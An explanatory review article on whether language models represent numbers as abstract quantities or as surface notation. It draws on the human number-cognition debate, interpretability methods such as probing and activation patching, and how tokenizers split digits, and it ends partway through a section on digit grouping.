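# Do language models compute over abstract quantities or over surface notation?

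## What would it mean to compute over quantities and not numerals?

A large language model receives the numbers in a prompt as text. The number 580 may arrive as the digits 580, as the words "five hundred and eighty" or as 5.8 × 10². A person who can add 20 to one of these can usually add 20 to the others, but it is less certain that a language model can. The model might convert all three forms into one internal quantity and calculate with that, or its calculations might stay tied to the characters in the prompt. Psychologists have debated the same question about people since the 1980s, with some arguing for a single abstract code for all numbers and others for several linked codes.

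Language models can plainly do mathematics, but how they handle numbers is an open question. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. Two organisations behind the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

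Language models, at least older and smaller ones, can make mistakes when comparing two numbers written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered about 94% correctly. Seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%, where guessing gives 50%. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

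### Quantities, numerals, notations and formats

A quantity is the number itself, and a numeral is a written or spoken form that stands for it. For example, 580, "five hundred and eighty" and 5.8 × 10² are three numerals for the same quantity. A notation is a system for writing numbers. The first numeral uses Hindu-Arabic digits, the second uses English number words, and the third uses scientific notation. Roman numerals and binary are also notations.

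The problem format is the context in which the numbers appear. "580 + 20 =" is an equation, "Ana has 580 stamps and buys 20 more" is a word problem, and print(580 + 20) is a line of code. These three differ in format but use the same notation. Rewriting "580 + 20 =" as "five hundred and eighty plus twenty equals" changes the notation but keeps the format, a bare sum.

Researchers often use "format" both for how numbers are written and for how a problem is presented, which makes their results easy to misread. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the switch from digits to English words, and reports that this switch lowered median accuracy across 13 open models from 87.4% to 36.4%. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) uses it for the difference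 between equations, word problems and Python code, all with the numbers in digits, and reports that much the same neurons do the arithmetic in all three. These findings don't contradict each other, because the two studies tested different changes.

### A definition from psychology

In 1998 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and Laurent Cohen proposed that adults rely on an abstract representation of number if their behaviour "depends only on the size of the numbers involved" and not on how they are denoted. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009), in *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*, quote this definition and add that, in the brain, a representation is abstract if the neurons that code a quantity are insensitive to the form of the input, so that the digit 7 and the word SEVEN engage the same neurons.

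Someone could pass the behavioural test without a shared representation of quantity. If they had separate neurons for digits and for number words, they would still judge 7 larger than 6 and SEVEN larger than SIX. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh make this objection to much of the evidence for abstraction in people. It applies equally to language models, because a model could learn one procedure for adding digits and another for adding number words, and make no errors with either.

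Failure is ambiguous too. A model that gets "five hundred and eighty plus twenty" wrong may have no procedure for adding word numerals, or it may have converted the words to the wrong numbers and then added those correctly. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers examine the model's internal values. They can do this in far more detail than brain scans allow. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh note that the smallest unit in a typical brain scan holds about 1.25 million neurons. Anyone with a copy of an open model can record and change each of its internal values.

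### How a numeral passes through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked, similar layers. Before the first layer, software splits the prompt into tokens, the pieces of text that the model handles as units. The three Llama 3 models that Naganna and colleagues studied have a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so 580 is one token, while "five hundred and eighty" is several. Other models split numerals differently.

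The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This is the token's embedding, and it is the same wherever the token occurs. Each layer revises the vector at every position in the prompt, and the vector at a given position and layer is called the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the update as a sum. With minor steps left out, it is

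hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output.

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so information in the embedding can persist to the last layer even if no later step uses it.

Attention lets each position draw on information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones. In 5.8 × 10² the exponent comes last, so the hidden state at "5.8" cannot reflect whether the number is 58 or 580. The same goes for "five" in "five hundred and eighty". The full quantity can be present only from the numeral's last token onward, and Yuchi and colleagues looked for it at that token. If 580 is a single token, though, its embedding may already hold the quantity.

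The other part of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each with two vectors. The better the hidden state matches the first vector, the more active the neuron becomes. The neuron then adds the second vector to the hidden state, in proportion to its activity. Naganna and colleagues build on earlier work in which single neurons became active for results within a certain range, or with a certain remainder or digit pattern. For example, one neuron might raise the scores of answers between 550 and 650, and another might raise the scores of answers ending in 00. Together they raise the score of 600, although neither computes 580 + 20.

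After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to select the next token. If 600 is one token, the model has to compute the whole sum in this single pass. An answer of several tokens needs further passes, each with the previous output appended to the prompt.

### What probes can and cannot show

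A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each entry of the hidden state by a weight and add up the results. To test for size, researchers collect hidden states for many numerals, fit the weights so that the output matches the base-2 logarithm of each quantity (about 9.18 for 580), and check the probe on numerals not used in the fitting. If its predictions are accurate, the hidden states contain information about size that a weighted sum can extract.

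A probe may succeed even if the model doesn't encode the property. It may be detecting something correlated with the property; in ordinary digits, for example, longer numerals stand for larger whole numbers. A complicated probe may also compute the property itself from other information in the model. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes and a control with randomly assigned labels, to measure how much a probe can achieve by fitting noise. They also warn that a probe's failure doesn't show that the property is absent, since the probe may be too simple for the way the model encodes it.

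Even when a probe gives a clean result, the model may not use what the probe found. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this in a transformer trained to count objects in images. In its last layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy from the image patches that contained objects, but replacing the hidden states there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but replacing a hidden state could change the model's answer from one object to two. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a language model that judged factual statements. The features that mattered most for the probe overlapped only weakly with those the model's output was sensitive to.

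### What activation patching can and cannot show

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and saves the hidden states, then runs it on a target prompt, replaces one hidden state with its saved counterpart, and lets the run continue. In an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), the source is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with Paris, and the target is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with Rome. If the patched run gives Paris, the copied state was sufficient to produce that answer in the new context.

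With numbers, the source could be "580 + 20 =" and the target "310 + 20 =". If copying a hidden state from the source into the target changes the answer from 330 to 600, the state carries something about 580 that the calculation uses. Because both prompts are in digits, that could be the digits 5, 8 and 0 rather than the quantity. A better test would use "five hundred and eighty plus twenty equals" as the source and keep the target in digits.

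Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, and that its results hold only for the sort of prompt tested. Copying a state from a run with the right answer into one without it tests whether the state is sufficient, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

Null results also need care because models can contain backup components that take over when a researcher disrupts the main one. A component the model normally uses can then look unimportant. Positive results can mislead too, particularly when the researcher patches only one direction within a hidden state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how that direction may combine two components. One differs between the two prompts but has no influence on the output. The other could influence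 the output but is normally dormant, meaning it does not differ between the prompts. Patching along the combined direction activates the dormant component, so the answer changes as predicted, but through a pathway the model was not using.

### Three claims of rising strength

"The model computes over quantities" can mean at least three things:

- Readability: in every notation, a probe can recover the quantity from the hidden states.
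- Shared code: the hidden states store the quantity in the same way in every notation, which is what an abstract code amounts to.
- Shared calculation: the model's arithmetic works on that shared code.

Each can hold while the next fails, as three toy models can illustrate. After a numeral, each model's hidden state has only two slots for size, plus any other information it stores about the tokens.

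| Toy model | Slots after "580" | Slots after "five hundred and eighty" | How it adds 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate codes | 580, 0 | 0, 580 | One adder for each slot |
| Shared code, bypassed | 580, 0 | 580, 0 | From the tokens, by one route for digits and another for words |
| Shared calculation | 580, 0 | 580, 0 | Adds 20 to the first slot |

All three models give 600 in both notations, so the behavioural test does not distinguish them. In the model with separate codes, the quantity is readable in both notations but the code is not shared. A probe trained on digits reads only the first slot and returns 0 for every word numeral. A probe trained on a mixture of the two notations can add the slots and be right every time, so its success does not prove that the code is shared. Yuchi and colleagues trained a mixed probe that recovered size almost perfectly from both ordinary and scientific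 notation, while probes trained on one of the two did much worse on the other.

In the bypassed model, digits and words share a code, so a probe trained on digits works on words without adjustment. But the addition doesn't use that code, so overwriting the first slot with 310 leaves the answer at 600. Real models could plausibly work this way because the shared code may be too imprecise for exact addition. Yuchi and colleagues' mixed probe had a typical error of about 2.3%, which for 580 is about 13 in either direction. The model's own code may be more precise than the probe could detect, but a code with the probe's precision could rank 580 above 310 without being able to distinguish 600 from 601, so exact addition would need another source of information.

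In the model with separate codes, copying the first slot from a run on "310" into a run on "580" changes the answer to 330, but only because both numerals are in digits. If the first run were on "three hundred and ten", the copied slot would contain 0. In the model with shared calculation, the answer becomes 330 whether the 310 was written in digits or in words.

Even a model that meets all three claims might use a numeral as its shared code. It could convert every number into decimal digits internally and add them column by column. Its code and its calculation would then be the same for every notation, but its behaviour would not depend on size alone. For example, 570 + 20 and 580 + 20 involve almost the same quantities, but only 580 + 20 requires a carry. If a model makes more errors on sums with a carry than on others of the same size, and does so in every notation, its calculation is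 independent of the prompt's notation but still depends on base ten.

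## What did the dispute about human number processing establish?

In the best-known theory of an abstract number code in people, the code uses base ten. Michael McCloskey, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed it with two colleagues in 1985. Jamie Campbell and James Clark published a rival theory in 1988, and in 1992 Stanislas Dehaene proposed a third that combines parts of both. Psychologists have since tested these theories on brain-damaged patients, students, bilinguals and monkeys.

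### Three theories

*Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing* (McCloskey, 1992) divides number processing into three systems. A comprehension system converts numerals into an internal code. A calculation system recognises the operation, retrieves memorised facts such as 9 × 4 = 36, and carries out procedures such as long multiplication. A production system converts the result into digits or words. The systems exchange numbers only in the internal code, so the calculation system cannot distinguish 4 + 5 from "four plus five". Transcoding, which means converting a numeral from one notation to another, also goes through the internal code. To read 580 aloud, a person converts the digits into the code and then the code into words.

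McCloskey writes the code for 5030 as {5}10EXP3, {3}10EXP1, meaning five thousands and three tens. He chose these symbols only to avoid confusion with ordinary numerals, but he does assume that the code pairs basic quantities with powers of ten. Calculation follows the same structure. To multiply 64 by 59, a person starts with the right-hand column, retrieves the product of 4 and 9 as {3}10EXP1, {6}10EXP0, writes down the 6 and carries the 3. The code is abstract because it is the same whether a number appears in digits or words. A code built on powers of eight would be just as abstract in this sense, but it would require carries in different sums.

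Campbell and Clark (1988), in *An Encoding-Complex View of Cognitive Number Processing*, reject the central code. In their view, a number activates many specific codes, including the look of a digit, the sound of a number word and the movements needed to say it. Any of these codes can activate any other, and any can take part in understanding, calculating or answering. The codes a person relies on depend partly on practice. They cite Japan, where most people learn the multiplication table as spoken rhymes. Some Japanese patients who could no longer produce the rhymes after brain damage largely failed to relearn the table by listening and speaking, but could relearn it by reading and writing. McCloskey objects that the encoding-complex view doesn't specify which codes people use for which tasks, and so makes no clear predictions.

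Dehaene's triple-code model, which Cohen Kadosh and Walsh described in 2009 as the most accepted of the three models, has one code for digits, one for words and one for magnitude. In this model, people use the digit code for calculations with several digits, the verbal code for counting and for memorised facts such as 7 × 8 = 56, and the magnitude code for comparing and estimating. Only the magnitude code is the same in every notation. Myers and Szücs (2015) note in *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific* that the model also has a direct route between digits and words, for tasks in which the meaning of the number doesn't matter. So a person could have an abstract code for quantity and still use words to multiply 7 by 8. If that is right, evidence that people compare numbers abstractly doesn't show that they calculate abstractly.

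### Reading errors after brain damage

McCloskey's main evidence came from people with brain damage. If damage removes one ability and leaves another intact, the two probably depend on different components. In 1969, Benson and Denckla described a man who, when asked for 4 + 5, said "eight" and wrote 5, but picked 9 from a list of answers. He could apparently understand and solve the problem, but not say or write the answer. Another patient, from a 1933 report, wrote "two hundred forty-two" as 20042. He had the right digits but could not arrange them by powers of ten.

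The most disputed case was HY, a 69-year-old man who had had a stroke. He read aloud nearly 5,000 numbers written in digits and got 14% of them wrong. For example, he read 17 as "thirteen" and 29 as "forty-nine". About 92% of his wrong words came from the same class (one to nine, teens, or tens) as the right word. HY did well on tasks that required him to understand digits without naming them. McCloskey concluded that HY converted the digits correctly and knew which class of word he needed, but often retrieved the wrong word from that class.

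Campbell and Clark reanalysed the same errors and found patterns within each class. HY tended to replace numbers with nearby ones, odd numbers with odd ones and even numbers with even ones. In the three classes, 59%, 71% and 60% of his errors preserved odd-even status, compared with about 44% if errors had been spread evenly over the other words. He also confused numbers whose digits look alike, based on eight people's similarity ratings of digit pairs. Together, nearness, odd-even status and visual similarity explained 50% of the variation in how often HY made each error, with visual similarity accounting for 19 of those percentage points.

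The effect of visual similarity is a problem for McCloskey's theory. If HY's trouble began only after he had converted the digits into an abstract code, their appearance should no longer have mattered. Campbell and Clark acknowledge that a direct link between recognising digits and producing words would explain the finding, but then the systems would no longer communicate only through the abstract code.

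HY could also match number words to digits, but he performed at chance when asked which of two number words was larger. Campbell and Clark took this as a sign that comparison depends on notation. McCloskey replied that the researchers had run the two tests months apart, while HY was recovering. When they repeated the comparison test in the later period, he got 40 of 42 right. Campbell and Clark had already asked for studies that tested every combination of input and output notation at one point in time, and McCloskey's group carried out two studies along these lines.

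One study tested PS, a 40-year-old financial planner who had trouble recalling the multiplication table after a stroke. The researchers gave her single-digit problems as digits, as written words and as dots on strips of paper, and she answered in each of these forms, which made nine combinations. On problems with the numbers 1 to 9, she got 12% wrong when they were in digits, 13% in words and 13% in dots. She also tended to miss the same problems in each form, and the correlations between forms in her error rates for individual problems ranged from 0.83 to 0.90. If she had stored multiplication facts separately for digits and for words, the stroke would have had to damage both stores in almost exactly the same way.

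The other patient, RH, was a 42-year-old chemistry graduate who had had surgery for a brain tumour. He did 12 transcoding tasks with numbers up to 99, covering every translation between digits, written words, spoken words and dots. The researchers assumed that each task has a comprehension step and a production step that fail independently, which gives

error rate = c + p − c × p,

where c is the chance of misunderstanding the input and p is the chance of producing the wrong output. The same four values of c and four values of p had to account for all 12 tasks. For reading digits aloud, c was 0.031 and p was 0.224, so the expected error rate was 24.8%, and RH's was 25.5%. On the other tasks the gaps between prediction and result were at most about 5 percentage points, and none was statistically reliable. When the researchers shuffled RH's error rates among the tasks at random, the model failed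 to fit in 498 of 500 attempts.

RH's results are good evidence that reading and writing numerals are separate steps with a common link between them, at least for short numbers. PS's results suggest that the same memorised facts serve every notation. Neither case shows that the common code represents quantity. McCloskey himself notes that PS might have converted every problem into spoken words and looked up the answer in that form. As tentative evidence for quantities, he points out that PS often gave the right answer to a neighbouring problem, such as 48 for 7 × 8, and that in 95% of these errors the number she had apparently substituted was within 2 of the correct one. But neighbouring problems are also next to each other in the multiplication table, so she could have confused them because of how she learned them.

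### Does notation slow the reading or change the calculation?

Healthy people are usually slower with number words than with digits. This is a notation effect, a difference in speed, accuracy or type of error caused only by the notation. It is compatible with all three theories, since number words may take longer to read. The dispute is about whether notation also affects the calculation.

To test whether notation affects the calculation itself, researchers vary both the notation and the difficulty of the problem. Suppose an easy problem takes 800 milliseconds in digits and a hard one takes 1,000. If using words only adds 300 milliseconds of reading time, the same problems should take 1,100 and 1,300 milliseconds in words. McCloskey's theory predicts this pattern, in which the effects of notation and difficulty add up. If the hard problem instead takes 1,500 milliseconds in words while the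 easy one still takes 1,100, the two effects interact, which suggests that the notation has also slowed the calculation.

Multiplication does show an interaction of this kind, because number words slow people down more on problems with larger numbers. But *About the influence of the presentation format on arithmetical-fact retrieval processes* (Noël, Fias and Brysbaert, 1997) found the same interaction in a number-matching task, which involves no multiplication. The interaction may therefore come from reading, for instance because the words for larger numbers are harder to read. The paper also found that the interaction disappeared from the multiplication task with practice.

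Noël and colleagues also looked at errors in which a number from the problem reappears in the answer, such as 9 × 6 = 36. One hypothesis was that these errors arise when reading the problem interferes with recalling the fact. Dutch speakers say the units before the tens, so 36 is "six-and-thirty", while French speakers say the tens first. If the hypothesis were right, the two groups should have made different types of error, but they made the same types.

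In a 1998 reply, Campbell continued to argue that notation affects calculation. Some of the best evidence for his position comes from the methods people use. In two later studies that Myers and Szücs describe, Campbell and his colleagues asked participants after each addition how they had solved it. Participants more often remembered the answer when the problem was in digits, and more often worked it out, for example by counting, when it was in words. One of these studies also found that odd numbers made addition harder, especially in words, but did not make multiplication harder. If the difficulty had come from reading the words, it should have appeared in both tasks.

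Notation sometimes changes the calculation, as when a person counts up from 8 to 12 instead of remembering that 8 + 4 = 12. But people need not have a separate store of facts for each notation. Words might bring the memorised answer to mind more slowly than digits, and someone who gets no quick answer may start counting. Both methods could still use a single code. The findings are evidence against the claim that notation affects only reading, but they leave open whether people have an abstract code.

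Myers and Szücs tried to separate reading from calculation by making people add a number they could no longer see. The first number appeared briefly as a digit or a word and then vanished. A second number appeared with a proposed sum, and participants judged whether the sum was right. The first number's notation affected their speed whenever the second number was a digit. It should have made no difference if participants had already converted the first number into an abstract code.

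People may remember a numeral in the notation they read and convert it only when they have to add. If so, they could calculate with an abstract code without storing numbers in one. In an earlier experiment by Szücs and Csépe, participants' speed differed depending on whether they had read the first number as a word or heard it spoken. Their speed with digits fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so the effect is not simply an advantage for digits.

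### Arithmetic in two languages

Bilinguals can do the same arithmetic with two sets of number words. In a 1976 experiment that McCloskey reviews, Marsh and Maki gave bilinguals problems in digits that required one, two or three additions, and had them answer aloud in either language. They were slower to answer in their less preferred language, but each further addition took the same time in both. McClain and Huang got the same result in 1982 when they also read the problems aloud in the two languages.

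These results suggest that participants did the addition the same way in both languages. As McCloskey points out, they could have used an abstract code, or they could have translated everything into their preferred language and calculated in that language. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

People don't always prefer to do arithmetic in their first language. *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations* (Anceresi, Zdanowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Filipino–English bilinguals who had learned arithmetic in English were faster and more accurate with digits or English words than with Filipino words. This fits the encoding-complex view, in which practice strengthens particular codes, but the participants may also have been quicker at reading English number words. *Bilingualism and Numeric Cognition*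 (Noël and Fias, 1998), a review of research on bilingual arithmetic, considers reading, producing the answer and short-term memory as alternative explanations for such differences.

In a 2008 experiment by Dehaene and colleagues, members of the Mundurucu, an indigenous people of the Amazon, pointed to where numbers belonged on a line from 1 to 10. Adults with more schooling spaced Portuguese number words evenly but placed Mundurucu words on a logarithmic scale, with larger numbers closer together. Differences in speed can't explain this result, because participants only had to point. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh argue that a shared abstract code would have put the two words for four in the same place. But the words may not have been exact equivalents for the speakers. Mundurucu has few number words, and people might use one of them for a range of quantities.

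### What the distance effect shows

People can tell that 7 is larger than 2 faster than they can tell that 7 is larger than 6. This is an example of the distance effect, in which two numbers are easier to compare the further apart they are. The effect appears with digits, English number words, two Japanese scripts and patterns of dots. Many psychologists have taken it as evidence for an abstract code, because 7 and 6 are close in quantity but don't look alike.

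The size of the distance effect can depend on the notation. In a 2008 experiment that Anceresi and colleagues cite, the next problem appeared 200 milliseconds after each answer, and the effect was smaller for words than for digits. Earlier experiments with gaps of more than 1.5 seconds found no such difference. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh think that longer gaps give people time to form expectations, and that these expectations hide differences in how people automatically process each notation.

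They also discuss experiments in which people see two numerals of different physical size and choose the one in larger print, while trying to ignore the quantities. Participants are usually slower when the numeral in larger print stands for the smaller number, which shows that they process the quantities without meaning to. In a 2003 experiment with Japanese readers, this happened with digits and with kanji, a script in which one character can stand for a whole number word, but not with kana, which spells words by sound.

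Some comparisons also depend on the individual digits. People are faster to compare 42 with 57 than 47 with 62, although both pairs are 15 apart. 57 has both a larger tens digit and a larger units digit than 42, whereas 62 has a larger tens digit but a smaller units digit than 47. People therefore don't seem to compare two-digit numbers only as single quantities. The effect is weaker with number words than with digits. A code like McCloskey's, which stores tens and units separately, could explain the effect, but not why its strength depends on notation.

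The distance effect might not depend on quantity. Anceresi and colleagues describe an experiment by Krajcsi and Kojouharova in which participants learned new symbols for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, but none for 4, 5 or 6. Participants compared the symbols for 3 and 7 as quickly and accurately as symbols for consecutive numbers. Their performance reflected the set of symbols they had learned, not the difference of 4 between the quantities. Krajcsi and colleagues argue that people store numerals as a network of associated items, much like a mental dictionary, and that closely associated items are harder to tell apart.

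### Evidence from the brain

The main evidence for an abstract code in the brain comes from the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe towards the back of the head. When people decide whether a number is larger or smaller than 65, for example, this area is more active for numbers close to 65, whether the numbers are written as digits or as words. It also responds to numbers whether people see or hear them.

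Brain scans are too slow to show whether these responses happen at the same stage of processing, so Libertus, Woldorff and Brannon (2007), in *Electrophysiological evidence for notation independence in numerical processing*, measured electrical activity at the scalp. In their first experiment, 12 people judged whether digits or groups of dots were larger or smaller than 5. Between 210 and 250 milliseconds after a digit appeared, the signal at the back of the head was more positive for digits close to 5 than for those further away. For dots, the pattern was reversed. A 1998 study had found the same reversal, which seemed to contradict the idea of a shared stage.

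Libertus and colleagues traced the reversal to an earlier response, about 155 milliseconds after the dots appeared, that grew stronger as the number of dots rose from one to six. They attributed it to visual differences between the displays rather than to the comparison. In a second experiment, 14 people compared groups of 8 to 30 dots with a standard of 15. The early difference disappeared, and the later signal was more positive for numbers close to the standard, as it had been for digits.

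This removes an apparent objection to a shared stage but is weaker as direct evidence for one. The matching results came from different groups of people who judged different ranges of numbers. More importantly, electrodes on the scalp can't distinguish between nearby groups of neurons. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh include this experiment among those in which similar timing could hide separate codes.

They argue more generally that the case for abstraction rests on failures to find a difference between notations. A study may miss a real difference because it has too few participants or its measurements are too coarse. A more sensitive method relies on neurons responding less when a stimulus repeats. If the same neurons code 8 and EIGHT, showing one after the other should weaken the response as much as showing 8 twice. In a 2007 experiment by Cohen Kadosh and colleagues, the response in the right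 intraparietal sulcus weakened only when a digit followed a digit.

The same experiment found no difference between notations in the left intraparietal sulcus, which is what an abstract code would produce. The researchers then tested this region with magnetic pulses. Participants saw the digit 7 repeatedly for 45 seconds and then judged whether pairs of numerals looked the same. The pulses changed how quickly they responded to digits, with the largest effect for 7 and smaller effects for numbers further from it, but had no such effect on responses to words. When participants first saw a number word for 45 seconds, the pulses affected responses to words but not to digits.

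However, another 2007 experiment, by Piazza and colleagues, found that a weakened response partly carried over between dots and digits. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh suggest that separate groups of neurons may be so closely connected that activity in one quickly spreads to the other. That is possible, but it makes their position hard to test with scans. If weakening that does not carry over is evidence of separate codes, and weakening that does carry over is compatible with them, no result of this kind could support a shared code.

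Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem. Diester and Nieder trained two monkeys over several months to match the digits 1 to 4 with the corresponding numbers of dots. The monkeys became about equally good with both, but hardly any of the number-sensitive neurons in their parietal cortex responded to both digits and dots. This is close to a real example of the toy model with separate codes, in which similar performance depends on different internal representations.

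More neurons responded to both digits and dots in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh don't count these responses as abstract representations, because they believe the prefrontal cortex performs operations on numbers but doesn't represent them, at least in human adults. The monkey data alone don't establish that distinction. Someone who rejects it could use the same recordings as evidence for a shared code that replaces the separate codes at a later stage.

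Cohen Kadosh and Walsh themselves accept a similar view. They propose that people first activate quantities automatically in notation-specific codes, and can then form a shared representation if the task requires one. In McCloskey's theory, by contrast, the shared code is a necessary step in all calculation.

Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's article appeared in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with replies from other researchers. The psychologist Daniel Algom objected to limiting tests of notation to automatic processing, and argued that even experiments that meet Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's conditions reveal a considerable core of shared abstract processing. Jessica Cantlon and colleagues defended abstraction with evidence from infants and animals. In *Numerical abstractness and elementary arithmetic*, Campbell and Metcalfe (2009) reviewed comparisons of problems such as 4 + 5 and "four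 + five", and concluded that different notations often lead people to use different processes.

### Predicting human comparisons from text

Anceresi and colleagues tested whether people's comparisons reflect the way numerals occur in writing. They used a version of fastText trained on about 11 billion words of Italian. This program assigns each word a vector based on the contexts in which it appears, and it gives 7 and "sette" (seven) separate vectors. They measured the distance between two numerals as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, so numerals that occur in similar contexts are close together. These distances correlated with true numerical distance at 0.86 for digits and 0.85 for words. A program that learns only from text can therefore reproduce much of the order of the numbers.

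In the second part of the study, 55 Italian university students chose the larger of two numbers, written either as digits or as words. The researchers left out pairs containing 1 or 6, because "uno" also means "a" and "sei" also means "you are". They then compared how well three measures predicted the students' speed and accuracy: the true distance between the numbers, the distance between the digits' vectors, and the distance between the words' vectors. They scored the predictions with the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. The table shows how far each measure's score was from the best in its row, and the researchers treated gaps below 2 as ties.

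| What the measure had to predict | True distance | Digit vectors | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with digits | 9.2 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Speed with words | 7.9 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Accuracy with digits | 0 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy with words | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0 |

Both text measures predicted speed better than true distance did. The results depended only partly on notation. Digit vectors best predicted speed with digits, and word vectors best predicted accuracy with words, but in the other two rows the notation of the vectors made no clear difference.

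Anceresi and colleagues conclude that people's representations of numbers reflect how they have encountered digits and number words in language. But the evidence for notation-specific codes is modest, because the students compared only 21 different pairs of numbers, with 1 and 6 excluded, and the digit and word measures correlated at 0.86.

True distance may also have been a weak baseline for the text measures. The true distance between 2 and 4 is the same as between 7 and 9, but according to most theories of an abstract magnitude code, people judge by ratio, which makes 7 and 9 harder to tell apart. Rinaldi and Marelli, who worked on both studies, had reported in 2020 that the use of number words in text follows a ratio rule. The text measures may therefore have done better because they contained information about ratios. Earlier studies that included ratio had conflicting results. In 2022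 the same group found that text measures predicted comparisons of number words better than ratio did, while in 2024 Ren and Libertus, who used an older method and a much smaller body of text, found the opposite.

### Tests that apply to any number-processing system

The dispute produced several tests that researchers can adapt to other systems, including ones that have no reaction times or brain scans:

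- **Compare errors problem by problem.** Give the same problems in every combination of input and output notation. If the notations share a calculation, the system should fail on the same problems in each, as PS did. Equal overall accuracy is weaker evidence, because two separate procedures can have the same error rate.
- **Include a task that requires reading but no calculation.** If a notation causes as much trouble when the system only has to match or copy numerals, the difficulty probably lies in reading them. Error rates need the formula that McCloskey's group used for RH. If reading fails 10% of the time and calculation 20%, independent failures give a combined error rate of 28%, not 30%.
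- **Look for effects of the digits.** Compare pairs such as 42 and 57 with pairs such as 47 and 62, in several notations. An effect that appears only with digits suggests that the system is comparing the numerals as written. If it is equally strong in words, the system may have a shared code that is still organised in tens and units.
- **Disturb one notation and measure the other.** Cohen Kadosh and colleagues did this with repeated numerals and magnetic pulses. In a language model, activation patching between a prompt in words and one in digits is a more precise version.
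- **Compare quantity with other predictors.** A distance effect alone doesn't show that a system represents quantity. Researchers should check whether ratio, similarity of use in text or overlap between the digits predicts its behaviour better than true distance does.

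## How does splitting numerals into tokens affect calculation?

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ in where they divide the same string of digits. Researchers can therefore move the token boundaries while keeping the quantity and the digits the same, which is a narrower test than changing the notation. If accuracy changes, the model's arithmetic depends on the token boundaries, which have no mathematical meaning.

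### How tokenizers divide digits

Early GPT models used byte-pair encoding for numerals as well as words. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Only common numerals get their own tokens, so 710 may have one when 711 does not (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), a researcher's blog post, points out that such a model has to relearn the rules of arithmetic for different tokens.

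Most developers have since adopted more regular schemes. Some tokenizers give each digit its own token. Others have a token for every string of up to three digits and split longer numerals into groups, usually starting from the left. Grouping saves computation because a long numeral needs only about a third as many tokens as it would with one per digit. A tokenizer can also group from the right, as people do when they write 1,234,567 with commas.

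The table shows which models use each scheme. Many of the entries come from Singh and Strouse, or from Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), who inspected published vocabularies in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*.

| Scheme | Tokens for 1234567 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular pieces | Depends on the text used to build the tokenizer | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1 |
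| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen up to 2.5, Gemini 2.5 |
| Up to three digits, from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models |
| Up to three digits, from the right | 1, 234, 567 | Possibly later Claude models |

The entry for Gemini 2.5 comes from Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*. They report that GPT-5, Llama 4, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 all use tokens of several digits. However, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the single-digit models, as Baeumel and colleagues found for earlier Qwen versions. The entry for Claude is only a rumour, mentioned in Hugging Face's study *From Digits to Decisions*.

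### One sum in two groupings

Take the sum 1234567 + 9876543 = 11111110:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 123, 456, 7 | 1, 234, 567 |
| Second number | 987, 654, 3 | 9, 876, 543 |
| Answer | 111, 111, 10 | 11, 111, 110 |

When the digits are grouped in threes from the right, the tokens of 1,234,567 and 9,876,543 line up by place value. The last tokens give 567 + 543 = 1110, so the model can keep 110 and carry 1. The middle tokens give 234 + 876 + 1 = 1111, so it can keep 111 and carry 1 again. The first tokens give 1 + 9 + 1 = 11. Each answer token depends only on the two tokens in the same position and at most one carry.

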